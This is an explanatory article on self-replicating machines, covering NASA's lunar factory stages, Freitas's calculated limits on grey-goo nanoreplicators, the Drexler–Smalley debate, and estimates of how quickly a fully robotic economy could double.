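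### Machines built so far

The NASA team proposed four stages of development. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy then does the same to prove that it can also replicate. In the second, the robot also assembles other products. In the third, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and must make the parts and the machines that make them. In the fourth, it starts from soil.

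Several groups have built machines that do some of the first stage or a little of the third. In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated robots made of motorised cubes. A tower of four cubes picked up four more and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath that year, developed a desktop printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. By 2008 one of these printers had made the plastic parts for another.

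| System | What it made or assembled | What it was given |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks, 1950s | linked blocks that cause loose ones to link in the same way | finished blocks, and shaking from outside |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | a second tower of four cubes | finished cubes with motors and processors, at known places, and electricity |
| RepRap printer, 2008 | plastic parts for another printer | plastic, motors, electronics, metal rods, screws and a person to assemble it |
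| Lano's simulated replicator, 2024 | copies of six small machines and their instructions | unlimited blocks of five ready-made types |

Lano's replicator exists only as a computer simulation, which leaves out gravity and fluid resistance and assumes that joined blocks never break apart. Borgue and Hein found that the other self-copying robots built before 2020 also used prefabricated parts.

The Cornell robot copied itself four times as fast as the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles, because nearly all the work had already been done in making the cubes. NASA illustrated the same point with a row of robots that are complete except for one fuse. The first robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into its neighbour. Its replication time could be a few seconds, but that doesn't measure how fast it could turn rock into robots.

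Engineers have made more progress on individual steps that a lunar factory would need. A printer has made plastic parts aboard the International Space Station since 2016, and the company Planetary Resources printed a metal object from meteorite powder. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026), a plan for observatories on the Moon, cites several studies that made building elements from imitation lunar soil by heating it, sometimes with microwaves, or by 3D printing. It proposes using real lunar soil for landing pads, roads, radiation shielding and telescope supports. These could make up most of a base's mass, so a lunar base might reach high closure by mass while still importing every motor, bearing and chip.

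## Nanomachines that consume the biosphere

Living matter contains both carbon to build machines from and energy to run them, so a replicator that could digest it would have an easier start than a factory on bare rock. Eric Drexler warned of such replicators in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularized nanotechnology, the building of structures atom by atom. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People soon called this scenario "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that consuming the biosphere would take about two hours if copying time were the only limit, but about 20 months after allowing for heat.

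### Copying time and power

Drexler's 1986 estimate of 1,000 seconds per copy assumes that an assembler arm places a million atoms a second. Freitas and Merkle quote his two reasons for thinking this rate plausible. Fast enzymes process almost a million molecules a second. An assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could swing back and forth that many times faster, so a million movements a second would be slow for its size.

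In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a desktop factory that weighs about a kilogram. Its smallest machines join molecules into blocks, which larger machines combine over ten stages. Freitas and Merkle put its output at about a kilogram an hour, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts. Freitas's 2000 paper cites the same book for a copying time of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

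A machine that only copies itself could be simpler than a general-purpose factory. Freitas estimated that it would need at least 70 million atoms, including those in its two arms and small computer. It would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, several hundred times less than an *E. coli* cell. One arm would take 70 seconds to place that many atoms and two would take 35, and he settled on a copying time of about 100 seconds. Faster arms might reduce this to one second, but he thought this was probably unachievable because the arms would run too hot. The chance that a tiny force sensor gives a wrong reading rises from 0.2 percent at 300 kelvins to 16 percent at 1,000.

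Copying in 100 seconds takes a lot of power. Freitas used Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram for the conversion energy. By the energy limit λ ≤ p/e, machines that grow by a factor of about 2.72 every 100 seconds then need at least a megawatt per kilogram, about 170 times what *E. coli* uses for growth in broth. A kilogram of them would use up the energy in a kilogram of wood every 19 seconds. At the density Freitas assumed, they would use two billion watts per cubic metre, twice the top of the range he gives for nanomachine designs.

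Rock could not supply such machines with enough energy. Natural radioactivity in the Earth's crust releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, and most rocks are already fully oxidised, so they cannot serve as fuel. Freitas therefore treated the biosphere as the main target.

### Spreading and scarce elements

Freitas put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms is carbon. Machines made mostly of carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Starting from one machine, the population would have to grow by a factor of e about 76 times to reach that mass. If each of these steps took 100 seconds, the growth would take 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. If each copy had to be complete before it started work, the population would need 109 doublings, which would take three hours.

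The machines would also have to travel to reach new matter. Without powerful engines, they could move no faster than the wind, at about 10 metres per second. Freitas calculated that they would need about 30 days to cover the Earth from one starting point. The time falls with the square root of the number of starting points, to three days for a hundred and six hours for ten thousand. A single colony would stop growing exponentially very early, at a radius of two kilometres, because its edge could not advance fast enough. This radius is given by 2v/λ, where v is the machines' top speed and λ is their exponential growth rate.

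Living matter also contains the wrong mixture of elements. Freitas compared the composition of three published designs, for a gear, a pump and a motion controller, with that of the Earth's crust and the human body, which he used to represent living things. The comparison works like NASA's extraction ratio for lunar soil. Dividing an element's share of the machine by its share of the better of the two sources gives the factor by which scarcity multiplies the copying time.

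| Element | Share of machine's mass | Share of best source | Copying time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | 3.7–8.0% | 0.20% (living matter) | 19–41 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.03% (crust) | up to 26 |
| Nitrogen | 3.6–25% | 1.3% (living matter) | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.4% | 0.7% (living matter) | up to 13 |
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% (living matter) | 1–3 |

If sulphur slows copying by a factor of 41, each copy takes over an hour and the conversion takes three and a half days instead of two hours.

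Sulphur would also limit the total mass of machines. By Freitas's figures, all living things together contain about 10¹³ kilograms of it, enough for between a tenth and a quarter of the machines that their carbon would allow. The rest of the sulphur would have to come from soil or rock. Freitas expected that careful choice of materials could avoid most of the trouble with nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine.

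### The heat limit

Heat slows the conversion far more than distance or scarce elements do. Freitas calculated the effect by balancing the heat the Earth receives against the heat it radiates.

1. About 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If the planet absorbs all of it, that is 343 watts for each square metre of its surface.
2. A nearly black surface radiates 343 watts per square metre at 281 kelvins, or 8 °C. This is the Earth's temperature in the model before any machines appear.
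3. Four degrees warmer, the surface radiates 362 watts per square metre. The machines can therefore release 19 watts per square metre, or about 10¹⁶ watts over the whole planet, some 500 times as much power as people now use.
4. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, processing 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter takes 5 × 10²³ joules.
5. Dividing this energy by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

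Faster conversion is possible only if the surface gets hotter. At 300 kelvins, the Earth can shed an extra 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. Machines that use a megawatt per kilogram would produce that much heat once they weighed about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001 percent of the biosphere. If they were already spread around the planet and had plenty of every element, they would reach that mass in less than two hours. Consuming the rest of the biosphere would require 17 more doublings, which Freitas estimated would take another seven months.

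During those months growth would be linear, and each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. A faster machine would gain almost nothing, because it would reach the heat limit sooner and at a smaller mass, and heat would then limit its growth. Scarce sulphur would also make little difference, unless extracting it raised the conversion energy, because slowing each machine by a factor of 41 would let 41 times as many work at once within the same heat budget.

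### Problems with the 20-month figure

Freitas's energy total is too high on his own assumptions. He allows 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although he expected no more than 23 percent of that matter to become machinery. His total is also five times the energy he calculates burning the entire biosphere would release, which is about 10²³ joules. The machines could collect the remaining energy from sunlight, but that would not warm the Earth any further, because the model already includes all sunlight as heat.

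The table compares the times for the two energy totals, using Freitas's formula for the heat that the Earth can shed.

| Surface temperature | Extra heat the Earth can shed (watts) | Time to release 5 × 10²³ J (Freitas's total) | Time to release 10²³ J (burning all living matter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C warmer) | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 20 months | 4 months |
| 300 K | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4 months | 3 weeks |
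| 373 K (water boils) | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 16 days | 3 days |
| 500 K (wood ignites) | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 days | 18 hours |

His figures of seven and 20 months are also not comparable, because he doubled the time only in the seven-month case. He did so to include the machines' earlier doublings, since he treated 5 × 10²³ joules as the heat from the last doubling alone. But that energy total already covers the whole biosphere, so the time should not be doubled, and seven months should be about four.

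The machines would get hotter than they would if heat spread evenly over the planet. According to Freitas, 99.98 percent of living matter is on land, which covers about 30 percent of the surface. If the heat stayed there, 10¹⁶ watts would warm the land by about 12 degrees, although winds would carry much of the heat out to sea. The thin layer of still air around leaves and grass would also trap heat. Freitas calculated that consuming the biosphere in about three hours would require a temperature difference of 7,000 degrees across a still layer one centimetre thick. Air that hot would not stay still, so the real difference would be smaller.

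The model also leaves out the greenhouse effect, which would make the surface warmer for the same waste heat, and the oceans, which would absorb much of the heat at first. Four degrees is therefore only a rough estimate of the warming from 10¹⁶ watts.

Even with these corrections, the two-hour conversion is impossible. Releasing 10²³ joules in 7,600 seconds would heat the surface to an average of about 830 kelvins, and the forests would burn before the machines could consume them. Drexler's "matter of days" is more plausible. Machines that could work close to the boiling point of water might finish in three days if their heat spread evenly, or in about 11 if it stayed over land.

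### Finney's objections

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) praised the numbers but disputed the conclusion that the world would have ample warning. He mainly questioned the conversion energy, noting that if it were 10 megajoules per kilogram instead of 100, seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas had chosen 100 because Drexler gave it as typical of processes designed without trying to save energy. Finney argued that machines that had to avoid detection by their heat would be designed to save energy.

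A wide range of conversion energies seems possible. Drexler's theoretical minimum is about 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, for a process in which almost every step is reversible, but Freitas knew of no design that came near it. An early popular account of nanotechnology, published online by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, estimated that making a block of product would take about as much energy as burning an equal mass of wood or coal releases, some 20 to 30 megajoules per kilogram. That would cut Freitas's times by a factor of three to five. The bacteria described earlier typically need about 10 megajoules per kilogram, though they make soft, wet cells.

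Finney and Freitas both compared nanomachines with plants, which take in 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. The comparison is misleading because the plant stores nearly all of that energy, so the figure is a poor measure of its waste heat. Dry wood is about half carbon and releases 19 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, or about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

Robert Bradbury, who had argued with Freitas about the energy figures before publication, replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that efficient machines would be slow. Diffusion moves molecules around a cell with little heat, but it takes time, and reversible operations save energy only when they run slowly. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient, and he expected early nanotechnology to waste more energy than living cells, which have had billions of years to improve.

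But once heat limits a population's growth, copying faster saves little time. Suppose a machine needs 10,000 seconds to copy itself, a hundred times as long as Freitas's, and uses 10 megajoules per kilogram. Its descendants reach the heat limit at 300 kelvins after about eight days. By Freitas's method, the rest of the conversion takes another three weeks, so the slow machines finish in a month, while the fast ones take seven months. Bradbury's trade-off protects the biosphere only if saving energy slows copying so much that growth would take many months even without a heat limit. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, each copy would have to take more than about two days.

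Finney also objected that the 20-month scenario assumes nobody would notice anything until the whole planet had warmed by four degrees, even if New York had already been lost. Bradbury agreed that people would notice much sooner, and said the paper was meant only to set limits. Freitas recommended watching for local hot spots with infrared satellites, which would give far more warning than monitoring the average temperature.

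According to Freitas, defenders who had detected the machines would still have to destroy them as fast as they copied themselves to hold the population steady. If a defender needs a time t to destroy one machine, and each machine makes a copy every τ seconds, the defenders must weigh at least t/τ times as much as the machines. The heat limit lowers this ratio, because τ grows from 100 seconds to months as the population approaches its final size. Very slow machines would be easier still to contain. Freitas estimated that plants and other organisms would regrow as fast as the machines ate them until consumption reached somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere per year.

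Freitas proposed a permanent defence of about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would examine every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney thought it inconsistent to assume such advanced defenders but attackers less efficient than a green plant. Bradbury answered that monitoring could begin with existing instruments that measure heat and gases, and become more sophisticated as nanotechnology advanced. He thought defences prepared in advance would take days or weeks to deploy, so the difference between seven and 20 months would hardly matter. Bradbury was assuming that someone would already have built the defences and that they would work as intended, and Freitas's calculation doesn't support either assumption.

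### Machines that live on sunlight

Machines that run on sunlight add little heat to the Earth, so power limits their growth before heat does. Freitas considered machines that are built from common elements in rock, cover all the land, and turn 30 percent of the visible light into useful energy for eight hours a day. They would collect about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, enough to build 60,000 tonnes of machinery per second. In 2.6 years they would weigh as much as the present biosphere and would have consumed roughly the top centimetre of the land. At the same rate, they would need about three billion years to consume the whole Earth.

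Freitas's most alarming case is a machine that floats in the air and builds copies of itself from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. He calculated that each copy would take roughly 1,000 to 50,000 seconds, depending on the machine's size and the available light. A population that started from one machine and doubled every 2,750 seconds would block one percent of the sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. From then on the machines would shade one another, so their growth would be linear. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere.

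In a follow-up message, *Re* (2000), Finney called this "an amazingly virulent threat", but he doubted that anyone could build a working replicator from only four elements. The two-day figure also leaves out the time the machines need to spread. By Freitas's own estimate, machines that drift with the wind need about a month to cover the planet from one starting point. They might darken the sky over a region within two days, but they could darken the whole Earth that quickly only if they started from several hundred places at once.

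### The Drexler–Smalley debate

All these estimates assume that a machine can build things by placing molecules one at a time. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, did not think it could. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men debated this.

Smalley's best-known objections were that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and controlling each would require more fingers than could fit around the site. The fingers would also bond to the atoms they were meant to release. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold two reactive molecules in the right position and let them react, as enzymes and ribosomes do, while the other atoms stayed bonded to their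 neighbours.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it to argue against Drexler's machines. The enzymes that chemists know work in water and cannot make steel, silicon crystals or anything else that living things do not make. Drexler's machines would share those limits if they contained enzymes, and would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had developed if they worked dry. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but most of the time the wrong one, because the atoms must follow a precise path through many simultaneous movements to produce the right one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

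Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, from solutions or hot gases. Holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet. He calculated that, for well-chosen reactions, a machine could complete about a million steps per second as reliably as a computer switches its transistors.

The disagreement is mainly about how many reactions are reliable enough. A replicator with 70 million atoms needs tens of millions of successful steps for each copy. If one step in a million went wrong, each copy would contain about 70 errors. Drexler expected error rates as low as one in a trillion. At that rate, only about one copy in 14,000 would have an error. Smalley's objections do not show that such reliability is impossible, but the requirement is more demanding for a replicator than for most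 products because it must make all its own parts with these reactions, including the arms and the computer. Calculations alone cannot determine how many useful reactions are that reliable.

Ribosomes give some idea of how fast a molecular assembler can work. A ribosome adds at most 17 amino acids, or fewer than 300 atoms, per second, which is several thousand times slower than Drexler's arm. The enzymes he cited as evidence for a million steps per second repeat one simple reaction, whereas a ribosome must follow instructions, as an assembler would, to select each new unit from among 20 kinds. It also has to wait for the right unit to drift into place. A conveyor could remove that delay, so a machine might be faster than a ribosome, but the speed of simple enzymes is poor evidence that it would be thousands of times faster.

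Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* argues that assemblers would meet the same limits as bacteria, which cannot travel far unless something carries them and eventually run out of raw material. Bradbury noted that no single organism has ever taken over the biosphere. These arguments are good evidence against assemblers consuming the biosphere within hours. They are weaker evidence that a new kind of replicator would stop where bacteria do, because bacteria can digest only certain foods and face predators and competitors that evolved alongside them.

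A machine that lives in the open also needs equipment that a ribosome doesn't, because the rest of the cell does those jobs for the ribosome. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, cites a list of five abilities the machine would need: moving around, protecting itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, storing and reading its blueprint, breaking down whatever it eats, and building copies. Only the last makes new machinery. If the building equipment made up a tenth of the machine's mass, copying the whole machine would take ten times as long as copying that equipment alone. The 100-second estimate allows for little besides two arms and a computer.

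### Atomically precise fabrication in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. In 1989, physicists at IBM spent 22 hours arranging 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials with a scanning tunnelling microscope. At that rate, placing 70 million atoms would take about 5,000 years. Researchers now use the same type of microscope to position phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum processors. These processors are patterns in a crystal, made with large laboratory equipment, and have no moving parts that could build anything.

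On his web page *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that molecular technology keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". Even researchers whom Drexler inspired have moved towards wet, chemical methods. Shalizi doesn't blame this on stupidity or prejudice among scientists, and he expects powerful molecular technology to resemble biology more than clockwork. In 2003 Drexler complained that the belief that his machines were infeasible was holding back American research, and said that building them would need a coordinated engineering programme. The lack of an assembler is therefore weaker evidence against its feasibility than failure after a large, direct attempt would be.

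The method cells use is still the most successful way to make complex, atomically precise objects. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Laboratories usually make such proteins in bacteria or other cells, so production depends on the speed of ribosomes. If the first molecular replicators come from protein design, bacterial doubling times are a better guide to how fast they would replicate than Freitas's 100 seconds.

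### Factories that stay in one place

By 2004, Drexler himself had concluded that nanotechnology did not need free-living replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix proposed fixed factories that could make parts for more factories but could not move, run on natural resources or evolve. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) described systems that do not replicate themselves as a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture. Such systems could omit the equipment for moving, taking in raw material and surviving outdoors, and use more of their mass for production.

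A factory that needs purified chemicals and mains electricity would stop if it lost either, which makes an accident much less likely but does not rule out deliberate misuse. Phoenix and Drexler conceded that advanced nanotechnology could, with great difficulty, produce a free-living replicator, but they saw little reason for anyone to build one and worried more about other weapons. Freitas agreed that such machines would be undesirable and unnecessary, but pointed out that this would not stop someone from making them.

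Fixed factories could still multiply quickly at first. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a one-kilogram factory that copies itself in an hour draws 28 kilowatts. If every factory kept copying itself each hour, after about 30 hours they would together need more power than humanity now uses. After 39 hours they would have consumed as much feedstock as the world's annual output of plastic, some 400 million tonnes. From then on they could multiply only as fast as the power stations and chemical plants that supplied them.

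## A fully automated economy using today's methods

Human industry as a whole already has complete closure, which NASA could not prove for a 100-tonne lunar seed. It doubles only every few decades because it also needs workers, whom factories cannot make. If robots and computers did all the work, factories could put most of their output into building more factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated in 2026 that such an economy could double in about a year without any other new technology.

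### How much material the economy uses now

In 1970 the world used 30 billion tonnes of material, including crops, timber, fuels, ores and gravel. By the time the International Resource Panel published *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, annual use had reached 106 billion tonnes, or 39 kilograms per person per day. Use grew about 2.3 percent a year over that period, doubling every 30 years. Recent growth may be faster. The UN Statistics Division's *Responsible consumption and production* puts global consumption at 92.1 billion tonnes in 2015 and 115.1 billion in 2022, a rate that would double it in 22 years.

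At the 2022 rate, people would need 52 billion years to process a mass equal to the Earth's. They would need about 900 years if the rate grew by 2.3 percent a year, and 35 years if it doubled every year. But annual doubling could not last 35 years. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. After nine doublings they would use 10¹⁶ watts, which in Freitas's model warms the Earth by four degrees if the power comes from fuel or nuclear reactors. The economy would then process 6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms a year, and at that rate it would need 100 million years to process the Earth's mass. A solar-powered economy would avoid most of the extra heat, but after 13 doublings it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

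### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of metal. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. Von Neumann showed how to calculate an economy's maximum growth rate from such data.

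An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the method works. Steelworks make steel, and machine shops turn steel into machines for both industries.

| | Steelworks | Machine shops |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up per tonne of output | 0.2 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes |
| Machines needed to produce one tonne a year | 0.8 tonnes | 0.8 tonnes |
| Machines that wear out each year | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the economy starts with 100 tonnes of machines.

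1. It puts 60 tonnes of them in the steelworks, which produce 60/0.8 = 75 tonnes of steel a year.
2. The steelworks use up 15 tonnes of that steel themselves and send 60 tonnes to the machine shops.
3. The other 40 tonnes of machines are in the machine shops, which can produce 40/0.8 = 50 tonnes of new machines a year. This takes 50 × 1.2 = 60 tonnes of steel, exactly the amount that arrives.
4. Ten tonnes of the new machines replace worn-out ones. The remaining 40 tonnes expand the economy.

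The growth rate is therefore 0.4 per year, and the economy doubles in 21 months. No other division of the machines allows faster steady growth. Putting more machines in the steelworks would leave some steel unused, and putting fewer there would leave the machine shops short of steel.

For any number of industries, the same accounting gives

x = Ax + Dx + λBx,

where x lists the output of each industry. A contains the materials that each industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output. In an economy whose industries all depend on one another, only one mix of outputs satisfies this equation with every output above zero. The λ that goes with it is the maximum growth rate.

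### Binder's estimate of about a year

In part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied this method to 398 American industries, using the government's tables for 2017, the latest detailed set. He combined them with records of each industry's equipment. He valued all of it, including roads, water systems and public power stations, at about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 percent.

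Binder then replaced the workers with robots, which each industry buys for its physical work, and computing, which it rents from data centres for all its work. A $30,000 humanoid robot that works around the clock does the job of about four people. At $30 an hour, its work is worth $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder used an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI processors performs 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Because it runs around the clock and people work only about 2,000 hours a year, it can replace about 130 of them. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

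The table gives the doubling times implied by his growth rates. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it. "Emergency use" means running plants day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Present use of plants | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers cost nothing | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing replace workers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
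| Mines and oil wells need twice as much equipment | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| New equipment and buildings start work late | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to run its plants at a rate between emergency use and nonstop operation. If it reinvested everything, it would double in 9 to 14 months. Machinery would grow from 1.1 percent of output today to 17.1 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, while robots would make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

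Robots and data centres take up so little of the output that their price affects growth less than one might expect. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time under emergency use would rise from 11 months to 18. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, which understates the effect he found. A tenfold increase may also be too small a test for computing, because the computing estimate for the human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, and its upper end is 100 times the figure he used. However, the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

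The result is not specific to the United States. With free labour and plants used as they are now, a coarser version of the model gives doubling times from 12 months for France to 21 months for Germany. Binder excluded Ireland and Britain from this comparison because their data are distorted.

These figures are for production methods designed around human workers. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how much faster the economy could grow if production were redesigned using existing or older technology, for example with cheap, short-lived buildings and without anything that exists only to accommodate people.

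### Ores, fuel and construction delays

Poorer ores would slow growth very little at first. Copper is probably the most troublesome of the bulk metals. Its average ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to mine ore with 0.15 percent copper, using 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. But even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate under emergency use would fall only from 0.788 to 0.770 per year, because mines account for a small share of the economy's equipment. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses.

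Copper would become much harder to extract later, once ore grades fell below roughly 0.1 percent. At those concentrations, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming their own minerals, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The economy would be close to that point when it had grown tenfold, after little more than three doublings. Calculations that assume fixed production methods therefore become unreliable after three or four doublings, although methods would probably have changed by then.

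Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that about a third of the 1.57 trillion barrels extracted so far went into building the equipment and structures that exist today. Building as much again would take 700 billion to a trillion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. Only about 1.5 trillion barrels remain, which is too little to build an economy five times the present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

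Switching everything to electricity would slow growth more than poorer ores would. At the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time under emergency use would rise from 11 months to 17 with nuclear power, and to 18 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not power a factory overnight, so the solar figure is too optimistic for present designs, though engineers could design solar plants to copy themselves faster. Binder's main table accounts for the switch only by doubling the equipment that mines and wells need, which has a much smaller effect. An all-electric economy with the same construction delays would take roughly 19 to 21 months to double, even if it consumed nothing.

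The average construction delay is only about half the building time, because workers install materials throughout construction. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, while most factories take one to two years. Binder assumed average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If the average delay for structures were two years and equipment started work immediately, the doubling time under emergency use would still be 17 months.

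Consumption has a larger effect than any of these. Economists often estimate how much a society would choose to reinvest with the formula

g = (λ − ρ)/η,

where g is the chosen growth rate and λ the maximum. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value the future, and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The last row of the table matches a ρ of 0.1 per year and an η of 1.5. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much after two years.

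### Why the first doubling takes longer

The maximum growth rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. If the imaginary economy described above started with 80 of its 100 tonnes of machines in steelworks, its machine shops could produce only 25 tonnes a year instead of 50, and much of the steel would go unused. It could reach the right mix in about nine months by sending every new machine to the machine shops.

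The American economy is further from the right mix. It makes many consumer goods and services but few machine tools. In part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated the fastest transition that would not lower anyone's present consumption, grouping the economy into 71 industries to keep the problem manageable. In his calculation, machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a small base. Energy production grows the slowest of the essential industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Binder used it as his measure of the whole economy.

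| Energy production reaches | Emergency use, no delays | Half-year delays, at most half of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 times today's level | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two. Scrapping shops, offices and houses to reuse their materials would save a few months at most, because people need most of them and they contain little that is useful in a factory.

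Starting on a much smaller scale would delay growth, but less than proportionally. In a simpler model, Binder imagines investors who build a separate robot economy and reinvest all its output. If they invest 13 percent of national income each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve.

All these times start from the day machines can do every job, so they leave out any years companies might spend learning to use the machines.

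### The case for doubling in days or weeks

In the Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also expect a doubling time of about a year at first, but think it could shrink to weeks or days. They describe three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, machines shrink towards the molecular scale, where they can copy themselves faster.

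Davidson and Hadshar reach the figure of about a year in two ways. First, American manufacturers own equipment and buildings worth about twice the value they add each year, so they could replace them in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better management by AI would cut this by a factor of two to four. The second method compares the price of a robot with the value of its work. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to a year or two because new factories would have to pay for themselves much faster than they do now, and then shorten it again because AI would do the design and management cheaply.

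The agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the comparison of capital with output, so their estimate from that method is not independent of his. That estimate also covers only manufacturing, whereas a self-copying economy would have to build power stations and mines too. The robot method is independent but includes several rough guesses. The note's appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for initial doubling times.

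The claim about days or weeks depends mainly on experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the cost of a robot to halve, and that each halving would double the growth rate. They calculate that if robots used 100 watts each, like a human body, 5 percent of the Earth's sunlight could run 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times as many humanoids as people had built by 2025. By the time there were that many robots, the doubling time would have fallen from a year to a few days on the slowest curve and to less than a second on the fastest.

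No bacterium doubles in anything close to a second, so the fastest curve cannot hold to its end. The slowest curve fits the energy limit better. If each robot weighs 70 kilograms and takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, robots on that curve would be using their full 5 percent of sunlight after about 24 doublings, which would take about seven and a half years. They would then be doubling every 12 days, so energy does not rule out doubling in weeks.

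A larger difficulty is that robots are only a small part of what an economy has to copy. In Binder's model, making robots and computing free raises the growth rate under emergency use from 0.79 to only 0.85 per year. For the economy to double in weeks, construction, metals, machinery and power would all have to become dozens of times cheaper to expand. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any one of these could hold back the rest.

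Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks, which shows that complex machines with brains can copy themselves quickly. But these animals eat food that other organisms have made, much as *E. coli* does in broth, and they don't have to smelt metal or build power stations, as an automated economy would.

### How many robots factories could make

Robot production today is tiny compared with what these forecasts require. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI study, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but they do not trust the trend because it started from such a small base. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 a year and took eight years to double.

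The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint and turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each kind for only 500,000 humanoids, even if no other machines used them. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Cameras, bearings and batteries would cause no such shortage.

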